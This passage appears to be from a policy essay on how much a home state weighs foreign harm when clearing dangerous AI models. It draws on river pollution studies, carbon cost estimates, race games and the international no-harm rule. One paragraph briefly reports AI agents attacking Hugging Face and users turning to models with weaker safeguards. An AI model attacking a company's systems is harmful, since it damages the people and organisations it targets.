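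But Narayan was complaining about lost access. Commercial pressure of this kind makes a home state more reluctant to withhold a model, and that reluctance is right only when the model is harmless.

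## Evidence from pollution that crosses borders

Governments have made too few decisions about dangerous AI models to show how much weight they give to harm abroad, but they have made many about river pollution, which raises the same issue. A factory far upstream of a border pollutes water that people in its own country will use, while one just upstream of the border mostly pollutes the neighbouring country's water. If governments care less about people across the border, rivers should get dirtier as they approach it. Economists have looked for this pattern in several countries and mostly found it.

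### Rivers that leave a country

Hilary Sigman's *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001) compares pollution in international and domestic rivers worldwide, using readings from a United Nations monitoring programme. Its main evidence comes from biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use as they break down sewage and other organic waste. Her companion paper, *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (2002), gives more detail on the data. Of the 291 stations that reported this measure, 96 were upstream or downstream of a national border, or on a river that formed one. According to the summary in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap 2026), pollution was 40% higher where rivers left a country.

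That figure is uncertain because Sigman's estimates change when she allows each country to have its own usual level of pollution. If the countries with many border stations happen to be dirty for other reasons, a simple comparison will overstate the border's effect. But if a government chooses a lax standard for the whole country because so much of its waste flows abroad, the adjustment will remove the effect Sigman was looking for. Upstream countries also have a reason to report their cleaner readings, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

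Sigman also tested whether trade leads countries to pollute shared rivers less. One might hope for a similar effect in AI, because Britain and others can put commercial pressure on the United States. Outside the European Union, rivers shared by countries that traded more were cleaner, but the effect was small and depended on how she set up the comparison.

Dams follow a similar pattern. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, found that major dams are more common in parts of river basins some distance upstream of a foreign country. They also found some evidence that water treaties and finance from multinational lenders reduce the effect.

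### Moving the border in Brazil

A border region may be polluted for reasons unrelated to the border, perhaps because land there is cheap or because an old trading town grew up at the crossing. The best way to rule this out would be to move the border and change nothing else. Brazil has come close to doing this, because districts there often split off to form new counties. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000.

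*Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) combined maps of these changing borders with 5,989 readings from 372 pairs of monitoring stations. The stations stayed in place while the borders moved, so the same stretch of river could be compared under different borders. Pollution was 1.5% to 3% higher for every kilometre closer a station was to the border where the river left the county. If that rate held for ten kilometres, pollution would be 16% to 34% higher at the border than ten kilometres upstream. Each additional border between two stations added about 3% to pollution.

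Counties don't split at random. A district might break away because it is growing fast, which would also make its river dirtier. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore compared counties that had all split but whose borders had moved by different distances. They also found no sign of the pattern in the years before each split. The evidence is weaker for two other predictions of their theory, that pollution rises fastest in the last few kilometres before a border and that its trend changes abruptly on the other side. The estimates mostly fit these predictions, but there were too few readings close to the borders to be sure.

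The likely cause is sewage from settlements near the river. Satellite images of lights at night show that counties let more of these settlements grow in their downstream parts, and many Brazilian settlements have poor sewers. A mayor could harm the next county without planning to, by being strict about building where the sewage would reach local voters and relaxed about it elsewhere. The effect was smaller where upstream and downstream counties could cooperate more easily.

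### Chinese provinces and their neighbours

In 2001 China's central government told its provinces to cut water pollution by roughly 10% within five years, and let each province choose where to make the cuts. Cai, Chen and Gong (2016), in *Polluting thy neighbor*, studied industry along 24 major rivers between 1998 and 2008. They didn't have water readings for those years, so they measured the output and number of firms in seven polluting industries, such as paper and chemicals. They used cleaner industries and counties away from the rivers as controls, so that they would not mistake general economic growth in a border county for a deliberate attempt to shift pollution to the neighbours.

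After 2001, a province's most downstream county had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties. The effect was much weaker before the national order to reduce pollution. Officials also collected pollution fees more leniently in those counties, and private firms, which respond most to enforcement, accounted for most of the extra activity. The order therefore seems to have moved some pollution towards provincial borders. By 2005, the country's main measure of organic water pollution had fallen by only 2%.

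The next five-year plan made local leaders' promotion depend partly on chemical oxygen demand, another measure of organic pollution, including at stations on provincial borders. If it rose in the province downstream, that province's leaders could complain. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, studied the results at 499 stations. The central government ran these stations, so local officials had little chance to tamper with the readings.

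Before the reform, border stations averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre, about 70% more than stations inside provinces, according to the American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015). Afterwards, pollution fell everywhere, but it fell by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders, which closed nearly two-fifths of the gap. The improvement was greater where leaders were young and could still hope for promotion. New paper mills also opened farther from the border stations. This mattered because the paper industry produced about 2.5% of industrial output but nearly a third of industrial chemical oxygen demand, according to an earlier version of the study, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013).

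Mercury, phenol and petroleum are worse for health, but their levels at the borders did not fall significantly because no official's promotion depended on reducing them. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes a similar problem with Chinese water rules that took effect in 2003. Local officials enforced the rules on the firms that the central government tracked and let the others keep polluting.

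### How much do governments discount their neighbours?

In Brazil and China, officials neglected people downstream who were their own compatriots, so hostility to foreigners can't explain the neglect. Elections can't fully explain it either, since Chinese governors don't face voters. In both countries, officials seem to have looked after the voters or superiors who controlled their careers. This makes it more plausible that an American regulator would neglect Kenyans without any ill will.

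The evidence from the United States is more mixed. Grant and Langpap used water samples from randomly chosen places, which avoids the problem of states choosing where to put their own stations. They found that water quality, measured by dissolved oxygen, was 3.5% worse within 50 miles upstream of the point where a stream left a state, and that oversight of polluting firms was 38% worse near borders. Local environmental groups, many of which work on both sides of a border, offset between 6% and 40% of these gaps. But according to Cai and colleagues, a 2012 study by Konisky and Woods found more inspections of polluting plants in counties along state borders than in the interior.

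These percentages don't measure how heavily a government weighs harm to its neighbours. Suppose it charges polluters in proportion to the harm it cares about, and pollution near the border is 40% higher than it would be if the government counted harm to everyone. If a 1% lower charge leads firms to pollute 1% more, the government must be counting about 70% of the harm. If firms respond only a fifth as strongly, it must be counting less than 20%. So when pollution is expensive to avoid, a government can almost entirely ignore its neighbours and cause only a modest rise in pollution. The river studies are good evidence that governments discount harm to their neighbours, but they provide little evidence of how much.

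### The social cost of carbon

American climate policy is unusual because officials put the discount in writing. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage from one more metric ton of carbon dioxide, and agencies have used it to decide whether a rule is worth its cost. A rule that costs $20 for each ton it avoids is worthwhile if a ton does $50 of damage, but not if it does $7.

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so most of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States happens abroad. In 2010 a working group under President Obama decided to count the damage worldwide. The group estimated that between 7% and 23% of it would fall on the United States. The lower figure came from one of its climate models and the higher one from the American share of world output. By 2016 its central estimate of the worldwide damage from a ton emitted in 2020 was about $50 in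 2018 dollars.

President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017 and sent agencies back to older guidance, which concentrates on effects within the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued new estimates that ignored damage abroad. It also changed its use of the discount rate, the percentage by which future losses count for less with each year of delay. The Obama group had used 3% for its central estimate, while the EPA gave results of about $7 a ton at 3% and $1 a ton at 7%. The rate makes a large difference for damage that comes late. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $52 today at 3%, but only $1.15 at 7%.

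In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the old and new estimates at the same rate of 3%. Counting only American damage reduced the figure from $50 to $7, and raising the rate to 7% reduced it further to $1. Each change lowered the figure by a factor of about seven, so excluding foreign damage explains only part of the drop from $50 to $1.

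| Period | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Damage from a ton emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | Everyone's | 3% | about $50 |
| Trump, 2017–2020 | Americans' | 3% | about $7 |
| Trump, 2017–2020 | Americans' | 7% | about $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Everyone's | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 | Everyone's | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, from 2025 | Nobody's, in most decisions | None | No figure |

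President Biden restored the worldwide estimate in 2021. The EPA was therefore already counting harm to everyone when the estimate later rose to $190, and that rise came from a lower discount rate and newer models of climate damage. With the even lower discount rates the EPA also considered, the estimate reached as high as $340. In percentage terms, the increase from $50 to $340 is almost as large as the one from $7 to $50.

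On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group again and told the EPA to consider dropping the figure. In May the White House told agencies to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas damage only where a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, which was the basis for its climate rules for cars.

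A government that cared only about Americans would still use about $7 a ton, so national selfishness can't explain this last step. An official figure of zero means the government either doesn't believe the estimates or gives more weight to the industries that would pay for the rules. The same may be true of a government that declines to regulate AI. If so, persuading it to care about foreigners would achieve little.

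### The case for counting only Americans

The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi argued in 2016 that American agencies should normally focus on benefits to Americans, because Americans pay most of the cost of American rules and the laws and executive orders behind those rules mostly aim to protect them. They also worried that if a climate rule gives foreigners full weight, it isn't obvious why immigration or defence policy shouldn't do the same, and hardly any voters have agreed to that.

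In one of their examples, the EPA expected its proposed limits on power plants to bring $30 billion a year in climate benefits by 2030, at a cost of $7.3 billion. If Americans receive only 7% to 23% of those benefits, their share is worth $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion, which is less than the cost. The EPA also expected large health benefits from cleaner air, mostly in the United States, so the rule would still have passed a cost-benefit test that counted only domestic benefits, but a rule without such health benefits might have failed.

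The consistency objection is strong against anyone who thinks governments must always treat foreigners and citizens alike. It is weaker against Goodin's view that a state may favour its citizens when it hands out benefits but not when it lets them damage other countries. Emissions and cyberattacks that use a badly secured model both cause such damage, while immigration policy raises different questions.

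### The case from reciprocity

Peter Howard and Jason Schwartz, who work on regulation at New York University, replied in 2017 that the United States has reason to count worldwide damage even if its government cares only about Americans. A ton emitted in India harms the United States as much as a ton emitted in Ohio. Americans therefore gain when other governments count worldwide damage, and those governments are more likely to do so if the United States does too. If every country counted only its own losses, each would emit too much and nearly all would be worse off.

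The argument depends on how other countries respond. Suppose the United States pays $20 to avoid a ton of emissions and saves $7 of damage at home, for a net loss of $13. Each extra ton that other countries avoid in response saves it another $7, so it roughly breaks even if each ton it cuts leads to about two more tons of cuts elsewhere. That may happen after a successful negotiation, but it is a lot to expect from an accounting rule. Canada had based its own figures on the American worldwide estimates, and it kept counting worldwide damage after the United States stopped in 2017. This suggests that the United States could benefit from other countries counting worldwide damage without doing so itself.

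Howard and Schwartz could fairly reply that four years was too short for cooperation to break down, and that Canada may have expected the next president to reverse the policy, as he did. Still, reciprocity is a better argument for an agreement between countries than for one country acting alone.

The argument from reciprocity is weaker still for AI. Every country emits carbon dioxide, so every country can offer to cut its own emissions in return. China could respond to American caution about AI with caution of its own, but Kenya has no frontier developer to restrain. Appeals to reciprocity may therefore protect the countries that can endanger the United States and leave out most of the others.

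### From rivers to models

Some of this evidence applies fairly well to AI. Chinese provinces kept their pollution rules in border counties but collected the fees less strictly, so an outsider who read only the rules would have noticed nothing. The same could happen under California's impartially worded AI law. The unmeasured mercury also suggests that a regulator judged by how well it handles biological risk may do that job well and neglect fraud against foreigners.

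But river pollution is close to the case where a government has the least reason to count the harm it causes. Near the exit border, almost all the harm falls on the neighbours, so h is close to zero. For a dangerous AI model, Americans might bear anything from 5% to half of the harm. People abroad also use AI models and lose something when a developer withholds them, while people downstream of a paper mill get little benefit from it. Both differences bring b and h closer together, so a home state should be less lenient about AI than a province is about the last few kilometres of river before its border.

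Governments also have less control over where harm from AI falls than over where pollution falls. A province can put its dirtiest factory next to the border, but a developer that releases one model everywhere can't ensure that any resulting pandemic starts in another country. The comparison with pollution works better for warnings about break-ins, which a developer can give to one country and not another.

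Carbon is the closer match in one respect, because its damage is worldwide and has to be estimated before it happens. It also shows that a government can hide a discount on harm in its damage estimate. In the earlier example, the best threshold for the world was 1%. A home state with 60% of the benefit and 14% of the harm, about the share in the EPA's domestic carbon estimate, would choose 4.1%. An official who counted everyone but thought the damage was a seventh as large would choose 6.6%. The first official has to admit to ignoring foreigners, but the second official's optimism is harder to detect because no one publishes a table of AI damage estimates that outsiders could check.

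Pollution also leaves evidence. Scientists can test the same water every month, and an affected country can often trace the harm to its source, as the United States did with fumes from a Canadian smelter in the Trail Smelter case. Kahn and his colleagues could see within a few years that officials had changed their behaviour. By contrast, an AI regulator that clears models with a 5% chance of being dangerous will be right 19 times out of 20, so it could ignore the risk to other countries for a decade without making a visible mistake.

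## What happens when several countries set their own thresholds

A selfish government with the world's only frontier developer would be too lenient whenever its share of the benefit exceeded its share of the harm. When several countries have developers, each government also suffers from the others' leniency, and all of them can end up worse off than necessary, even by selfish standards.

### A game between two developer states

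Suppose that two countries, A and B, each have a frontier developer and must choose between a strict and a lenient decision threshold. Being strict costs a country 6 in lost profit and lost use. Each lenient country causes expected harm of 20 worldwide, of which A bears 5, B bears 5 and all other countries together bear 10. These invented numbers give the following payoffs:

| A's choice | B's choice | A | B | All other countries | Whole world |
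|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | −6 | −6 | 0 | −12 |
| Strict | Lenient | −11 | −5 | −10 | −26 |
| Lenient | Strict | −5 | −11 | −10 | −26 |
| Lenient | Lenient | −10 | −10 | −20 | −40 |

Whatever B does, A saves 6 by being lenient and bears only 5 of the extra harm, so it gains 1. The same is true for B. Both therefore choose leniency and lose 10 each, although they would lose only 6 each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Barrett (1999) warns that if countries play such a game only once, leaving each to decide for itself is "fatal to the collective good". A and B would both gain from a joint promise to be strict if a treaty or something else made them keep it. Keeping the promise would also spare all other countries a loss of 20.

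If A and B each bear only 1 of every 20, the payoffs change:

| A's choice | B's choice | A | B | All other countries | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | −6 | −6 | 0 | −12 |
| Strict | Lenient | −7 | −1 | −18 | −26 |
| Lenient | Strict | −1 | −7 | −18 | −26 |
| Lenient | Lenient | −2 | −2 | −36 | −40 |

Both governments still choose leniency, but now neither regrets it, because each loses 2 instead of the 6 it would lose if both were strict. They therefore have no reason to promise each other strictness, even though other countries lose 36 when both are lenient. A deal that suited both the United States and China could therefore leave Kenya unprotected. Other countries would gain enough from strictness to compensate A and B several times over, but somebody would have to organise the payment.

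If the two developer states bear equal shares of the harm, a joint promise helps them only if each bears more than 3 of every 20. A state that bears more than 6 will be strict without a promise. Real shares are unlikely to be equal. If harm fell on countries in proportion to population, the United States would bear about 0.8 of every 20 and China about 3.4. If both states were lenient, China would bear 6.8 in total and the United States 1.6, so China would want a joint promise and the United States would refuse. If we weighted deaths by income, as in the pandemic example, the American share would be about 7, so the United States would be strict without a promise.

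The game so far leaves out competition for customers. Suppose that a lenient country also takes 3 in business from a strict one. Leniency is then worth 9 to each country, whatever the other does. A country that bears 7 of every 20 in harm would be strict if it had the only developer, but becomes lenient when it has a rival. If both countries bear 7, they lose 14 each, instead of the 6 each would lose if both were strict. Without the rivalry, neglecting harm to foreigners would not have made either government lenient.

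### Weakest links, best efforts and sums

Protection from dangerous models is a public good. A public good is usually defined as one that a person can use without leaving less for others and that, typically, nobody can exclude others from using (Whiteside 2009). A lighthouse is the standard example. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the supply.

Some goods need only a single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, and a country with enough to lose may do it alone. Others depend on the weakest link, the country that does least. Polio, for example, can spread again from the last country that still has it. Limiting climate change depends on the sum of every country's efforts. Barrett's talk *Why Cooperate?* (Carnegie Council, 2007) uses all three examples. His book has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, in which countries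 agree on what they ought not to do.

Setting a strict threshold is a form of mutual restraint, since the country withholds or limits something it could have released. But the effect on the rest of the world can follow any of the other patterns. When each country's models cause damage separately, for instance when agents break into foreign websites, the harms add up, as in the game above. Downloadable weights are much closer to a weakest-link problem, because one release may be enough to ruin the effort. Unlike with polio, only countries with a capable developer matter, so Kenya can neither ruin the effort nor save it. Better tests for dangerous abilities are a best-effort good, so Britain can improve every regulator's decisions by paying for a test that works, even if nobody else contributes.

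### Why the most lenient developer state matters most

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a strict threshold in another country does little to keep that capability from criminals. The global threshold is then, in effect, the most lenient one among the countries whose developers have the capability. This is less true of hosted models, because developers and foreign governments can still restrict them. But a criminal who can buy from several companies will choose the one with the weakest checks.

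Victims of an attack sometimes turn to a model with weaker restrictions. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, Soumya Awasthi of the Observer Research Foundation recalls that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself against OpenAI's agents with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards got in the way and the company switched to a downloadable Chinese one. Awasthi concludes that uneven safeguards push users towards the weakest restrictions. The case fits that conclusion, but Hugging Face had a good reason to switch, and one case is little evidence of how many attackers do the same.

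Even impartial governments would sometimes clear dangerous models, because their tests make mistakes, and one country's mistake can harm the others. In the earlier example of test scores, the globally optimal cut-off missed 1.4% of dangerous models. If five countries each tested a different, equally dangerous model and made independent mistakes, the chance that at least one would clear its model would be about 7%. With the selfish home state's cut-off, which missed 17%, the chance would be 61%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Regulators use similar tests, so their mistakes would probably overlap, which would make the true figures lower.

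One advantage of the weakest-link case is that a joint promise to be strict can hold without any punishment, as long as each country believes the other. Suppose a single release does all the damage, 40 worldwide, and a second adds nothing. Countries A and B each bear a quarter of it, as in the first game. If both are strict, they lose 6 each, and if both are lenient, they lose 10 each. If only one is lenient, it loses 10 and the strict one loses 16. Each country therefore does better by matching the other's choice. If each bore only 2 of the 40, however, each would be lenient whatever the other did.

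Writers on a race for superintelligence disagree about which of these games it resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says its opponents see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a "trust dilemma" in which states that understood the danger would prefer mutual restraint. Both arguments are about disasters large enough to ruin the racing states, so they don't help much with harms like fraud against Kenyans.

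Strict countries can also lead others to raise their standards. In *Harmonization...What Else?*, Maggi and Mrázová show that countries' standards can converge without any agreement when firms have fixed costs of complying with different rules. A developer that sells one hosted model everywhere might therefore follow the rules of the strictest large market. Maggi and Mrázová add that this kind of convergence may be inefficient, so the resulting standard may not be the best one for the world.

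### If a rival will release it anyway

Developers and officials can defend leniency by saying that a rival will soon release the same capability, so restraint is pointless. This is false in the first game. If B is lenient, A still spares the world 20 by being strict, and gives up 6 to do so. Being strict isn't in A's selfish interest whether B is lenient or strict.

The argument is stronger for downloadable weights. If r is the fraction of the harm from A's model that would happen anyway because of B's, A's strictness prevents 20(1 − r) of harm, which justifies the loss of 6 only if r is below 70%. Above that, even an impartial government should allow the model's release. The suspension of Fable 5 may have been such a case, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

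But r is easy to overestimate. The rival's model has to be about as capable, come out about as soon and have safeguards about as weak. Even a six-month delay gives hospitals time to install security updates. The rival may also fail, or its government may stop it.

The argument also assumes that the rival's decision doesn't depend on one's own. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described something like the second case in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too.

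If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a point at which one firm can stop and be confident that its rival will follow. In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, the technology never advances beyond that point. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The claim that restraint is pointless can therefore be self-fulfilling, because if one firm believes the claim, it has no reason to stop, and then neither does its rival.

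*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that players may race however large the catastrophe is. The simplest reason this could happen is that if player B will take the same risk whatever player A does, A faces that risk whether or not it races, so the risk doesn't affect A's choice. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether A's restraint can change what B does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices. Governments may be less responsive than people in an experiment, especially if they can't see what the other side is doing. Awasthi notes that when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower frontier development, Beijing dismissed the call as an attempt to hold China back.

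### Moving to a laxer country

A strict government may fear that its developers will leave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that regulators struggle to control a race to the bottom beyond one state's borders. It cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, with several programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72, however, had no prospect of training a frontier model.

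*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies, because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive data centres. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of export-controlled nuclear good. By 2030 the largest training run might need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and a company can't quietly move a run that size to a place with no AI law. Belfield admits that the argument would weaken if developers learned to train strong models with much less computing power or to spread training over many sites.

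No frontier developer is known to have moved its training abroad to escape a safety rule. Milder forms of undercutting are more plausible. A government might relax its rules to attract a data centre, or a company might release a model first in the country where it faces the least scrutiny. Competition for firms doesn't always loosen rules. In a model by Staiger and co-authors, governments use product rules as a form of protectionism to draw firms away from other countries.

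### What the race models add

In the games above, a country is either strict or lenient, but in race models competitors choose how much safety to give up to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

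Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they hate losing to each other more, and when risk-taking matters more relative to skill.

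The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for all three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the outcome in every row of the table is worse when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that transparency usually helps, because each team in this model chooses its level of safety only once and can't respond when a rival becomes more careful. So it can be dangerous for teams to know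 how capable a rival is, even if it is useful for them to know that the rival has stopped.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every competitor a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which implies that the disaster hurts them all equally. Countries would bear different shares of the harm. A smaller share has the same effect as more enmity, because enmity (e) measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If losing does a country 10 units of harm and a disaster does it 20, e is 0.5. If half of the disaster's harm falls on other people instead, e rises to 1. In the table's example with two teams, a μ of 1 and no information, this increase raises the probability of disaster from 0% to 50%. A government that disregards harm to foreigners is therefore more reckless in a race, even if it is no more hostile towards its rival.

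*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can learn more about a technology over time. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may advance one level in each period. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology safely. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the more powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster, where e is less than 1.

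Making a technology safer can lead to more disasters. In an example with low enmity, states hold back from using their most powerful version when it would cause a disaster 21% of the time. If safety research reduces that risk to 16%, they use the technology at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. More research eventually makes the technology safe enough that the overall risk falls again. A government might similarly clear a model because its safeguards had improved, even though they were still bad.

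*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be careful. The danger comes from a bitter rival that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning if it cuts corners. The AI race experiment fits this, since participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more often. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that racing ahead without safety rules makes a country more secure, and traces part of that claim to A.F.K. Organski's theory that a weaker side would be foolish to challenge a much stronger one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports Organski's theory only when the weaker side is very far behind.

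Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns with three states and when a disaster mainly hurt the state that caused it. They didn't examine disasters that mainly hurt bystanders, though affected states are usually bystanders. They also looked only at the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real races could go worse. The states in their model want a military or political advantage over a rival, while a government that clears a commercial model may want little more than tax revenue.

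In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research improves at a steady rate. Of the two main strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China. If it does, a government that would suffer little from a disaster would race, as firms do when the risk is low.

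### When separate standards are too strict

Trade economists have found that countries acting alone can also be too strict. *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) compares two rules. Under national treatment, the main principle of the World Trade Organization, each country sets its own standards and applies them equally to domestic and foreign products. Under mutual recognition, which the European Union uses internally, each country must in principle accept products that are lawful in the member country they come from.

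In Costinot's model, two countries have one firm each, and both firms sell in both markets. Each firm can make a dirty product or a clean one, and pollution harms only the country where people use the product. Suppose the clean version costs 0.1 more to make, on a scale where the keenest buyer would pay 1. The countries together do best if they require the clean version once the harm per unit exceeds 0.127. Under national treatment, each country requires it from 0.095, because its government doesn't count the foreign firm's lost profit. Under mutual recognition, each waits until the harm reaches 0.298, because it wants its own firm to sell more abroad and doesn't count the pollution there.

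The European Union's AI Act resembles national treatment, because it applies to both foreign and European developers who sell there. Most other countries are closer to mutual recognition, since they accept whatever a developer's home state allows it to sell. Costinot prefers national treatment when countries trade a lot in very harmful goods. Staiger and co-authors find that mutual recognition works well and national treatment doesn't, but they assume that using the product harms nobody else. Costinot's assumption fits dangerous AI models better, because their use can harm other people.

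*Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* (Maggi and Ossa, 2020) argues that the effect of lobbying on an international agreement depends on whether the agreement covers products or how firms make them. When one group of countries loosens its product standards, it buys more and world prices rise. This benefits producers everywhere, so they all lobby for looser standards. If they are powerful enough, an international agreement makes the standards too weak and leaves people worse off than no agreement would. Producers disagree about production standards, because each wants lax standards at home and strict ones for its foreign competitors. When lobbies are strong, an agreement on production standards tends to tighten them and leave people better off. Without lobbying, governments acting separately would make production standards too strict.

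A capability threshold can determine which models a company may sell in a country or what a developer must do during training. American and Chinese developers would both like a lenient threshold for sales, and their combined influence could make an agreement worse. For training, each would like its rivals to face a strict threshold. International rules on development are therefore somewhat more promising than rules on sales, at least where industry is strong. Maggi and Ossa leave out cross-border harm, though they acknowledge that it would add a reason to cooperate.

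In both trade models, the harm from a product stays where people use it, so a country can protect itself by refusing to import it. Refusing to import an AI model stops some harm, such as faulty advice from a local company's chatbot. It doesn't stop a worm, a fraudster who phones from another country, or a pandemic that a terrorist started abroad with the model's help. A Kenyan ban would take the model away from Kenyan hospitals while leaving it available to anyone outside Kenya who wanted to attack them.

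The importing country in the earlier example wanted the home state to withhold a model at a 0.34% chance of danger. If the importing country's own ban would prevent only a tenth of the harm it would suffer, it should wait to ban the model until the chance of danger reaches about 3.3%. A country that seems unconcerned about foreign models may therefore be very worried about them but have no useful way to keep the harm out.

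## The duty not to harm other countries, and whether it covers AI

Countries that can't keep out harm from a foreign model may still have a legal claim against the model's home state. Under the no-harm rule of international law, a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent activities on its territory, or otherwise under its control, from causing significant harm to other states. This standard is called due diligence, and it doesn't require the state to guarantee that no harm occurs. Courts have developed the rule mostly in disputes about smoke, rivers and, in one case, naval mines, and no international court has applied it to AI.

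### From a smelter to the climate

The most famous case concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. The same smelter later led to the *Pakootas* lawsuit. In the 1920s its owners raised output and built chimneys 409 feet high, and sulphur dioxide drifted down the valley onto farms in Washington State. The owners offered to buy the land, but Washington didn't let foreigners own property. In a 1935 convention, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)*, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide about the rest.

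In 1938 the arbitrators awarded another $78,000. The United States had asked for about $2 million, partly for lost business and for the violation of its sovereignty. It also argued that the fumes had stunted crops that looked healthy, but did not convince the arbitrators.

Their final decision, in 1941, is the one lawyers quote. They held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another, if the case is serious and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing". They found no new damage but still imposed controls. The smelter had to run instruments that measured the gas and keep to hourly limits on sulphur that varied with the season and the weather. During the growing season, if a reading reached 0.3 parts per million for 40 minutes and the wind was in the wrong direction, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. In the worst air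 conditions it had to stop altogether. These rules resemble an AI safety framework, in which a measured level triggers a fixed response, but they were imposed on the company rather than written by it.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In the convention, Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage, and the arbitrators relied on both American and international law, as the convention required.

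The *Corfu Channel* case arose in 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, never decided who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and hadn't warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

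Governments wrote the environmental version of the rule at a UN conference in Stockholm in 1972. Under Principle 21 of their declaration, states may exploit their own resources but must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control don't damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats this and adds that states may pursue their own "developmental" policies as well as environmental ones. Neither declaration is a treaty, but the ICJ recognised the duty as part of international law in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. That opinion did not conclude that using nuclear weapons is always illegal, so a state can owe this duty and still be allowed to do something extremely dangerous.

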